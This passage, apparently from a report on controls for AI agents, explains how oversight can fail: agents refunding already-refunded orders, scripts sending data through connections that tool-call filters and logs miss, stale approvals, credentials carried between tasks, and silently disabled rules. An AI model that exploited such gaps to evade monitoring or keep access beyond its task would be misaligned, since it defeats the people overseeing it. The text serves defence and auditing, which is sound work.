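In the refund row, suppose an agent is allowed to refund up to $100, and it refunds $80 for an order that the company has already refunded. This can happen without an attacker, a secret or any suspicious text. A rule that checks the order's history before each refund would prevent the mistake, much as the airline gates described earlier checked the booking database, but somebody has to think of the rule first. The log may not show whether the customer received the money. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, records whether it allowed an attempt but doesn't verify the outcome.

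The script is dangerous when a bundle checks only tool calls, because the bundle's filter, access rules, flow rule and log can all miss the same connection. A default-deny network blocks that connection unless the script is sending its data to a permitted address.

The service that performs an action can easily reject an expired approval by checking the expiry time. That check is easy to omit when the approval is just a note in the agent's history. Jing's reusable approvals were a similar mistake. Microsoft warns of a related problem with its own toolkit, which doesn't track the credentials an agent keeps between tasks. An agent given email access for one task may therefore still have it during the next.

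Switched-off rules are the hardest case to notice, because normal work continues and the technical file still accurately describes the control as designed. If the filter belongs to the same tool, the same setting may have disabled it too. A fingerprint of the active rules in every log entry would help an auditor, provided the tool records it accurately. A more direct test is to attempt a harmless action that the rules must deny, such as sending an email to an outside test address, and check at the mail service that it never arrives. Toyoda and colleagues ran a similar test before each measurement, and a company could run one every hour from a system that the tool's administrators don't control.
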